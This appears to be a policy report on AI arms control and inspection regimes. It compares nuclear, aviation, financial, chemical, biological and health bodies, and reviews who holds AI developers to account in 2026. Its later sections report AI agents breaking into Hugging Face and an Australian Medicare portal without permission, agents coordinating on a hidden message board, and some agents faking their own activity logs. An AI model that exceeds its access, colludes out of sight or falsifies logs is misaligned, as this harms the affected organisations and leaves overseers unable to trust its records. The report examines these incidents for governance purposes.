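*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that some experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human existence and regard the nuclear comparison as a distraction from more realistic problems, such as infrastructure failures. The case for an inspectorate does not depend on persuading them, because a government that dismisses the idea of AI escaping human control may still want to know whether a foreign model can shut down its power grid.

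Rivalry is a harder problem. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth describes the United States and China as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating but each has reason to cheat. President Trump believes that "whoever wins AI wins" and that his country is slightly ahead, while China cannot slow down without accepting second place. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) likewise finds little sign of an arms control agreement and says only money and physical limits constrain the race.

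Inspection is meant for this kind of situation, because it makes cheating less attractive. Suppose a country would gain *G* from breaking an agreement secretly and lose *L* if others found out, and that inspectors would detect the violation with probability *p*. Cheating pays on average only if:

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need to catch just over half of all violations to deter it. If a government thinks the winner of the race will dominate the world and values the gain at nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90 per cent. Inspections that deter cheating in a moderate rivalry may therefore fail to do so in a race that both sides regard as decisive. Negotiators could respond by choosing rules that countries gain less from breaking. For example, a country gains much less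 from secretly skipping a safety test than from secretly continuing a training run that everyone else has stopped.

The *Foreign Affairs* critics doubt that the incidents of summer 2026 will produce lasting political pressure. These incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale harm, whereas the atomic bombings of 1945 made the danger of nuclear weapons clear to everyone. The critics do not think the world can wait for a comparable AI disaster.

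History partly supports both points. Fear of nuclear war clearly helped make the later agreements possible, but the Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, the IAEA opened only twelve years after the bombing, and the NPT came into force after 25. Even after a disaster, governments still have to agree on which institution to build and learn to trust each other. The lack of a comparable AI disaster is a good reason to expect only modest agreements for now, but not to stop preparing stronger ones.

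### The nuclear regime was slow and incomplete

The critics in the text that Minval translated side with those who give inspectors little credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states. They add that some governments stopped pursuing the bomb for their own reasons. Sweden and Switzerland found it too expensive, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, joined the NPT only in 1992. The critics also attribute 81 years without nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

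The examples about cost and democracy are fair and should lower expectations of what an AI agency could achieve alone. The Cuban crisis has less to do with inspection, because it involved the arsenals of two nuclear powers, which the IAEA has never controlled. The critics give inspectors too little credit when they write that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq's largest effort to enrich uranium came after the Israeli raid of 1981, and inspectors dismantled it in the 1990s.

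An AI agency would need to learn faster than the IAEA did. Four years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the agency's statute, and another forty before the Additional Protocol. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double twelve times in the first four years. A treaty that fixed its inspection methods in advance would be out of date before inspectors could apply them.

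In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from this history that experts should prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. He suggests an exchange between experts on verification and warns against planning only for the worst case. This warning is useful because negotiators who insist on catching every conceivable violation may reach no agreement.

Panda also considers definitions both "really annoying" and critical. To set its detection goals, the IAEA had to decide how much plutonium counts as a significant quantity. For AI, experts would have to settle when a training run begins and ends if a company keeps improving the same model for a year, and whether a fine-tuned copy counts as a new model. They can work on both questions before any government agrees to admit an inspector.

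## What do other international bodies show about monitoring and enforcement?

Governments have set up international bodies to oversee aircraft, banks, chemical plants and disease outbreaks as well as nuclear material. The most effective ones could usually rely on members to withhold something an offender wanted, such as new flight routes or trade. Bodies that could only ask questions and publish the answers achieved less, and even the strongest had trouble with powerful states.

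### What 224 studies found about treaties

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 studies gave enough detail to pool their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, a co-author says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

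Researchers found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended, but they found no significant effect in the other five fields they studied: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security. Some treaties may even have done harm. Studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

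The team also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. This finding is discouraging for the Compact, which asks technology companies for "auditable public reports" but has no means of enforcing the request.

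There are good reasons not to generalize this finding to all treaties. The analysis covered about one in 4,700 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist. Security treaties are especially hard to study because governments hide violations and success often means that nothing happens. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may lack rigorous studies. A field where treaties have no measurable effect on average can also still contain a success, such as the ozone treaty.

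The pooling method adds another difficulty. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty). A Z-statistic measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was. A treaty that cut pollution by 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.2 would score 5, while one that cut it by 20 per cent with a standard error of 20 would score only 1.

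Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments choose which treaties to join. They may accept sanctions mainly where they already expect to obey, in which case the treaties with enforcement would have done better even without it. The finding is still a useful warning to negotiators who hope that reporting alone will change behaviour.

Treaties negotiated in small groups did better than those with hundreds of participants. Treaties from UN agencies had no measurable effect, while those from economic organisations such as the OECD did have one. Poirier and Hoffman think large negotiations may weaken a text as more countries demand concessions. The studies also found larger effects around the time of signing than after a treaty entered into force, so the attention and contacts that come with negotiating may matter more than the legal duty. This is mildly encouraging for a forum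 like the Dialogue, which can bring governments together but has no power to bind them.

The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it cannot show how a bilateral deal between the United States and China would fare. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, is a reason for caution. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but they could no longer properly check each other's compliance.

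### Aviation: auditing governments and closing markets

A government that licenses an airline vouches for it to every country where the airline lands. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, checks whether governments do this properly. It says that it audits national aviation authorities and does not directly audit airlines or airports. The International AI Organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would similarly certify governments.

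Auditors work through a standard list of questions about matters such as aviation law, the training of inspectors and the investigation of accidents. They then calculate a score:

effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 600 satisfactory answers to 800 applicable questions scores 75 per cent. Every question has the same weight, so the score alone does not show whether the gaps are dangerous. ICAO therefore has a separate category, the "significant safety concern", for a state that creates an immediate risk by letting an airline, for example, keep operating below minimum requirements. ICAO sends the technical details of the concern to all its member states, which can decide how to protect themselves.

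States sign a memorandum that obliges them to answer requests for information. If a state doesn't reply in time or sends an incomplete answer, the auditors can record a deficiency. The UN's AI Panel has no such arrangement with governments or developers.

By January 2025 ICAO's auditors had covered 187 states, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. The *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67 per cent for audits from 2022 to 2024. Governments scored 57 per cent on resolving known safety problems and 63 per cent on continuing surveillance, two of the three weakest elements. An AI auditor should probably also expect countries to pass good laws long before they have enough qualified people to apply them.

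Audits can lead to improvement. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), and 91.45 per cent after a follow-up mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The mission checked whether Nigeria had fixed the problems found in the earlier audit, so the higher score is evidence that its regulator improved, but not direct evidence of fewer accidents.

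ICAO cannot close any country's airspace. The best-known sanction comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which began to develop its own assessments of foreign regulators after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. The FAA uses ICAO's eight elements of safety oversight to place each country in Category 1 or Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing services to the United States but may not add new ones, including flights sold jointly with American airlines. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rica lost the Category 1 rating it had held for more than two decades.

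This arrangement sensibly has a UN agency write the standard and audit governments, while a country with a valuable market decides whom to admit. But it mainly burdens countries that need access to someone else's market. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) put Bangladesh and six small Caribbean states in Category 2, and China in Category 1. The FAA does not rate the United States.

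### Money laundering: public lists and nervous banks

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, operates without a treaty. Its roughly 40 members agree on recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. To evaluate each country, experts from other governments study its laws, visit it to interview officials and banks, and rate whether the rules exist and whether they work. The members then debate the report before adopting it.

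The task force puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", with a plan for fixing them. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and calls on members to take countermeasures. It cannot fine a government, but foreign banks may respond to a listing by checking payments more closely or turning business away. While Pakistan was on the grey list, from 2018 to 2022, it passed new laws and convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India accuses Saeed of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

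The pressure works less well on the United States, which is at the centre of the financial system. In 2016 evaluators gave it the lowest rating for identifying the real owners of companies, but the task force did not list it. Banks can avoid Pakistani customers at little cost, but hardly any can stop using the dollar. In January 2021 Congress enacted a law that required companies to start reporting their owners in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

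Full evaluations have happened only about once a decade, which is far too slow for AI. The basic method could still be useful because governments could begin peer reviews of AI regulators without negotiating a treaty. They would need a substitute for the banks, perhaps cloud providers and insurers that avoided developers from listed countries.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol gave countries a commercial reason to join. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying gases from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to ban exports of the gases to those countries. The treaty also restricted trade in products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

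The ban became more effective as membership grew. The treaty took effect only once its members accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption, so a producer outside it could lose two thirds of its potential market at once. When members accounted for 90 per cent, an outside producer had only a tenth of the market left. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* describes how an agreement negotiated by 24 countries in 1987 came to include every UN member. Developed countries phased out the best-known group of these gases by 1995, and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

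Substitutes and financial aid also made joining easier, so the trade ban only partly explains why countries joined. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* reports that some scholars describe ozone as a "benign" problem for the European Community because its members' interests largely coincided. Disputes over polluted rivers are more "malign", because countries upstream and downstream want different things. The competition to build the most capable AI looks closer to the river disputes.

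The ozone treaty also benefits from evidence that no government controls. In 2018 scientists reported that one banned gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists discovered the problem without inspecting any factories. A secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, so an AI agency would depend much more on access.

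### Chemical weapons: strong inspectors and a determined cheat

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has broader powers of entry than most international bodies. A convention in force since 1997 requires its 193 members to declare any chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. By July 2023 they had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

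Inspectors also visit private chemical plants that make or use certain chemicals with both civilian and military applications. Companies accept these visits under rules that protect confidential information, and the chemical industry helped develop the procedures before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Private ownership and trade secrets therefore do not rule out an AI inspectorate, but checking what an AI model can do is much harder than counting barrels of a listed chemical.

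Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state at short notice. No government has ever done so. A country that accused a rival and found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a similar demand itself. An AI treaty with challenge inspections could have the same problem, so it would be better to let inspectors choose some sites at random, which requires no accusation.

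Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them. But reports of chemical attacks continued. At first, OPCW fact-finders could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who. A separate OPCW-UN investigation could name those responsible, and blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of that investigation's mandate in 2017.

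In 2018, OPCW members voted to let the organisation identify who had carried out chemical attacks. Its investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks, which Syria and Russia denied, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was too weak to worry a government fighting for its survival, and inspectors gained much better access only after that government fell in December 2024. Before then, they had still destroyed a large stockpile and documented the later attacks. The 2018 vote shows that members can give a technical body a new power by majority vote when the Security Council is deadlocked.

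### Biological weapons: why the talks failed in 2001

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on relevant laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not submit them, and nobody checks the reports that are submitted. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation.

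In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their 2001 draft would have required states to declare important facilities, allowed visits to some of them, provided for investigations of suspected violations and created an organisation to run the system. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that the measures would fail to catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. Wasil and colleagues also cite the concern about proprietary information. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks.

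The American objection had a real technical basis. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a laboratory may clean it before inspectors arrive. A small sample can become a large stock in days, so tracking quantities is of little use. Supporters of the protocol answered that inspections would still make cheating riskier and more expensive, and that a modest chance of detection was better than none. The convention still has no inspectors. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that his government would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system.

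Frontier AI shares some of these difficulties, since a model has both harmless and harmful uses and anyone with the file can copy it. But the large data centres used to train frontier models are much easier to find than biological laboratories. This would help little if negotiators demanded near-certain detection before accepting any inspection, or if companies persuaded their governments that every inspection would leak secrets.

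### Disease outbreaks: a duty to report bad news

The World Health Organization (WHO) depends on governments to report health threats. Its International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, require a state to notify it within 24 hours of concluding that an event could become an international emergency. WHO may also ask a state to verify reports from unofficial sources, and the state then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO has no right to enter a country and cannot punish one that fails to report or reply.

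*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* lists the Regulations among the binding treaties on health emergencies and biological weapons. None of them mentions synthetic biology, but lawyers generally read their principles as applying to new technologies. An AI treaty could likewise require states to report any incident with serious effects abroad, regardless of how the model worked, so that new training methods would not make the treaty obsolete.

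The system performed poorly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in early January, but the sequence was not public until one team released it on 11 January. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and WHO declared an international emergency ten days later. Many governments then did little for weeks, so faster reporting alone would not have been enough.

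Countries also have an incentive to neglect their duty to report, because reporting can hurt them. When South African scientists quickly announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. Similarly, if a government reports a dangerous AI failure, customers might abandon its leading developer. An incident register would work better if members agreed to penalize concealment but not prompt reporting.

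### What carries over to frontier AI

| Regime | What it watches | Who reports | Right of entry | Sanction | Result | Does frontier AI meet the same conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | National regulators | Governments and auditors | By agreement | Other states refuse new flights | Nearly all states audited; uneven quality | Partly: regulators can be audited, but many countries have none for AI |
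| Money laundering | Laws and how they work | Governments and peer reviewers | By agreement | Public lists, wary banks | Reforms under pressure; little leverage over the US | Partly: cloud providers could play the banks' role |
| Ozone | Production and trade | Governments, with independent air measurements | None | Trade ban on outsiders | Worldwide phase-out | Poorly: chips are traded goods, but models have no safe substitute |
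| Chemical weapons | Weapons and chemical plants | Governments and inspectors | Strong, with short-notice inspections | Suspended rights, referral to the UN | Declared stocks destroyed; attacks in Syria continued | Partly: data centres can be inspected, but files can be copied |
| Biological weapons | Nothing systematically | Governments, without checks | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Secret Soviet programme undetected | Mostly, and this is a problem: use is hard to judge from outside |
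| Disease outbreaks | Possible emergencies | Governments and unofficial sources | None | None | Slow reporting in 2020 | Yes for incidents, including the incentive to hide them |

Aviation is probably the most useful model for a first AI agreement, though it has limits. It works through national regulators and allows private ownership, and the UN carries out audits but leaves sanctions to other countries.

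### An aviation-style scheme for AI developers

Suppose that a medium-sized country has one frontier developer, which sells $2 billion worth of AI services a year, 80 per cent of it abroad. The country has joined an agreement under which every member must license its frontier developers and test their models before release. The process would go roughly like this:

1. International auditors examine the country's law and regulator. They find satisfactory answers to 120 of 160 questions, a score of 75 per cent.
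2. In the regulator's files, they discover that the developer has been operating without a licence and released its latest model without the required test. They report a significant safety concern to all members.
3. The government promises to correct the problem but misses its deadline.
4. The United States, the EU and other large markets downgrade the country. Its developer may keep serving existing customers with existing models, but may not launch new models there or sell them through local cloud companies.
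5. The government hires qualified staff, licenses the developer and has the model tested. After a follow-up visit, the other members lift the restrictions.

The freeze suits AI fairly well because hospitals and businesses would not suddenly lose a service, while the restriction would fall on new, untested models. If the developer's foreign sales of $1.6 billion were growing by 50 per cent a year, it would forgo up to $800 million in the first year. A competent testing office might cost $50 million, so the government would have a strong reason to comply.

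Members could increase the pressure by refusing to export advanced chips to the country, as under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. This would limit the developer's next training run as well as its sales. It would also affect a company that used its best models only internally and so had no foreign market to lose.

If the auditors reported the United States, its government could no longer act as the main enforcer, and its developers have a huge home market. Countries that shut out new American models would deny their own companies some of the best tools available. They could not rely on withholding chips either, because American companies design most of the advanced ones. The Netherlands and Taiwan control essential steps in making those chips, but both depend on the United States for their security and would be very reluctant to use this power against it.

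Banning unsafe products also protects an importing country less when the product is AI than when it is an aircraft. Barring an unsafe airliner from landing in Paris prevents it from crashing there, but a model banned from sale in France could still attack a French hospital's network from a server abroad, and users could download an open-weight model despite the ban. A ban on sales would also come too late to prevent failures during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

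However, the United States is not completely immune to this kind of pressure. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed a day later. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had acted. Other regulators had stopped trusting one aircraft model without cutting off air travel with the United States.

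They could do so because the danger was visible and airlines had other aircraft to fly. A group of countries might likewise refuse one American model after a serious failure. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, so refusing that model would set its users back by months rather than years. The replacements would have to pass the same tests, and the group would need to be large enough to withstand American retaliation.

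## Who holds frontier AI developers to account today, and what could a UN body add?

No UN body can demand anything from a frontier AI developer. The EU has had that power since August 2026, backed by large fines, and a few American states have it on narrower matters. Most other governments learn only what the companies choose to tell them. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 tested these arrangements. In the Australian case, OpenAI had no clear duty to warn the affected country and little idea whom to warn, a modest gap that an international body might fill.

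### Who can demand what

| Who asks | Legal force | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Binding law | Documents on request, and its own tests of a model | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, corrective orders |
| California | Binding law | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House task force | Disputed: officials call reporting an obligation | Incident reports | None announced |
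| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors whom the companies hire | Publicity |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Models before release, when companies agree | Publicity, or action by others |
| International network of institutes | Voluntary | What members choose to share | None |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | The company's promise | Potentially deep, on the company's terms | Publicity |

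The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, four weeks after its powers began. In some of them, it asked developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, and the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the answers are inadequate.

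Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, that is €1.2 billion. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. The EU's AI Office also runs an inbox where developers' staff and contractors can report anonymously, which could be its only way of learning about an incident that managers would rather keep quiet.

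California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, and sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). These summaries are valuable because companies use their newest models internally first. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 13 minutes.

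New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a faster deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Congress could override both laws by passing the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would replace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a commentary from July 2026, objects that the bill does not tie this override to the new federal duties, so the override could survive even if a court struck down the duties.

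The Trump administration has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, ask it easy questions, and share the findings only with its own board.

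The signatories have at least accepted deadlines. In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported that they had promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and that the oversight committee was to meet by 31 January 2027.

The administration's position on incident reporting is less clear. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called reporting a national security obligation on 9 October but named no penalty for companies that failed to report. Eight days later, the task force was still "considering" mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

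Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see far more than a regulator who reads reports, but the company can ask them to leave unless a law protects their position.

### The British institute loses access, then regains it

The UK AI Security Institute tests many leading models before release but cannot require developers to allow this. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the institute access, and said nobody outside the United States had access. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms to keep these models from the British until American officials had tested them.

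The White House dropped the request in October after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

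Britain and the United States both belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, but this did not prevent the block. Institutes can use the network to compare methods and results, but they can share only what companies and their own governments allow. If the best-funded institute in the world can lose its access after the US government intervenes, a country without an institute can hardly expect to see a model before release.

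### The Hugging Face intrusion

In both of the summer's test cases, agents that OpenAI was running internally exploited software flaws to enter systems they had no permission to use.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which noticed the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI took another four days to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, and no regulator had found the attack.

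Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. OpenAI and the research group METR also investigated. According to Mission Local's summary, METR found that around 1,200 agents discovered a hidden message board, 700 of them joined the attack, and some faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are a concern for inspection design because several proposals rely on a developer's records of what its systems did. METR had no legal right to investigate. In GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara says such voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

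California's law did not cover the intrusion. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, which it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The EU got further. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had breached three other organisations, told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission reportedly found their voluntary accounts insufficient, and in October it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. It received the answers on 24 November,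 KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports.

By early December the Commission had found no violation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules apply only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, which helps the Commission's case.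 If the companies won, the strongest regulator outside the United States would have little power over the stage at which these failures occurred.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one of the company's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

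| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
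| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its email said it had seen no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first.

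This happened even though OpenAI had said it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November 2025. Anthropic had a similar problem with detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company noticed only in late September.

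Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Medicare breach public in late September. Kwon apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, but OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

The government also ordered an urgent review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. They include considering a legal duty to report AI incidents by a deadline and a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, and his government plans to legislate in 2027.

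OpenAI responded better to the next breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that after another agent broke into a New South Wales government system, the company told the state government within 48 hours. Kwon credited new real-time monitoring of models in training. Nobody had fined OpenAI, but the first breach was already front-page news in Australia.

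### Was OpenAI held to account?

The two cases meet different parts of Bovens's definition of accountability.

| Part of the definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Present: the European Commission | Present: a parliamentary committee |
| Duty to explain | Disputed in the EU, absent in California | Weak: no AI reporting law, but strong political pressure |
| Questions | Present, in writing | Present, in public |
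| Judgement | Still to come | Present, but informal |
| Consequences | Bad publicity; an EU fine is possible | Bad publicity and plans for stricter law; no penalty by early December |

By this standard, Australia held OpenAI to account, though only informally. Bovens accepts damaging publicity as a sanction, and the company changed its conduct. The Hugging Face case may lead to much more formal accountability, but it was incomplete in December 2026.

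The Australian committee could question OpenAI only because the company had first admitted what happened. A company that kept quiet might have escaped scrutiny. Australia is also a rich country where American AI companies want to do business. OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents with its agents, and some of them may be in countries whose parliaments could not persuade a senior executive to come and apologise.

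### What the Panel and the Dialogue could have done

The Panel could have written a brief on the two cases without anyone's permission, and it had ample material once METR, Hugging Face and OpenAI had published their findings. Comparing the two cases with the incidents at Anthropic and Meta could have shown governments which safeguards keep failing. But the Panel has no right to company data, so it couldn't have obtained the logs or settled the questions METR left open. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio also belongs to the expert group that advises the EU's AI Office, but even if he saw developers' confidential answers in that role, he could hardly use them in a UN report.

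The timing of the Panel's reports was also unhelpful, because the first came out ten days before the attack on Hugging Face and the next is due in May 2027.

The Dialogue could do even less about a particular case. Delegates first met in July 2026, weeks after the Medicare breach but before any government knew about it. At the second meeting, Australia could describe its experience and propose a common form for reporting incidents. If other governments liked the idea, the co-chairs could record that in their summary, and each country would then have to write the form into its own law. The discussion would be useful, but nobody there could require OpenAI to answer questions.

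### What a duty to notify would have changed

Suppose a treaty had required the United States to make its developers warn any affected country within 72 hours of discovering an incident. WHO's rules on disease outbreaks already work through governments in a similar way. OpenAI would have had to alert Australia by 15 August, 26 days before it did so by email. If the treaty had also given each country an official contact point staffed day and night, the prime minister's office could have known that same day, 35 days earlier than it did.

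A duty that starts when a company discovers an incident does not make the company look for one, so it would not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare case. Noticing that anything had happened was the slowest stage, and only better monitoring inside the company could have sped it up.

A registry of incidents, like the one the 400 scientists proposed in October, could help a little with detection. When Hugging Face reported its break-in, the registry's operators could have asked every developer to check whether its agents had been active at that time. OpenAI took four days to connect the break-in to its agents on its own, so the gain would have been small in that case. It could be much larger for a little-known victim. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions to their developer. Without them, a hospital or ministry may see an intruder but never learn whose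 agent it was.

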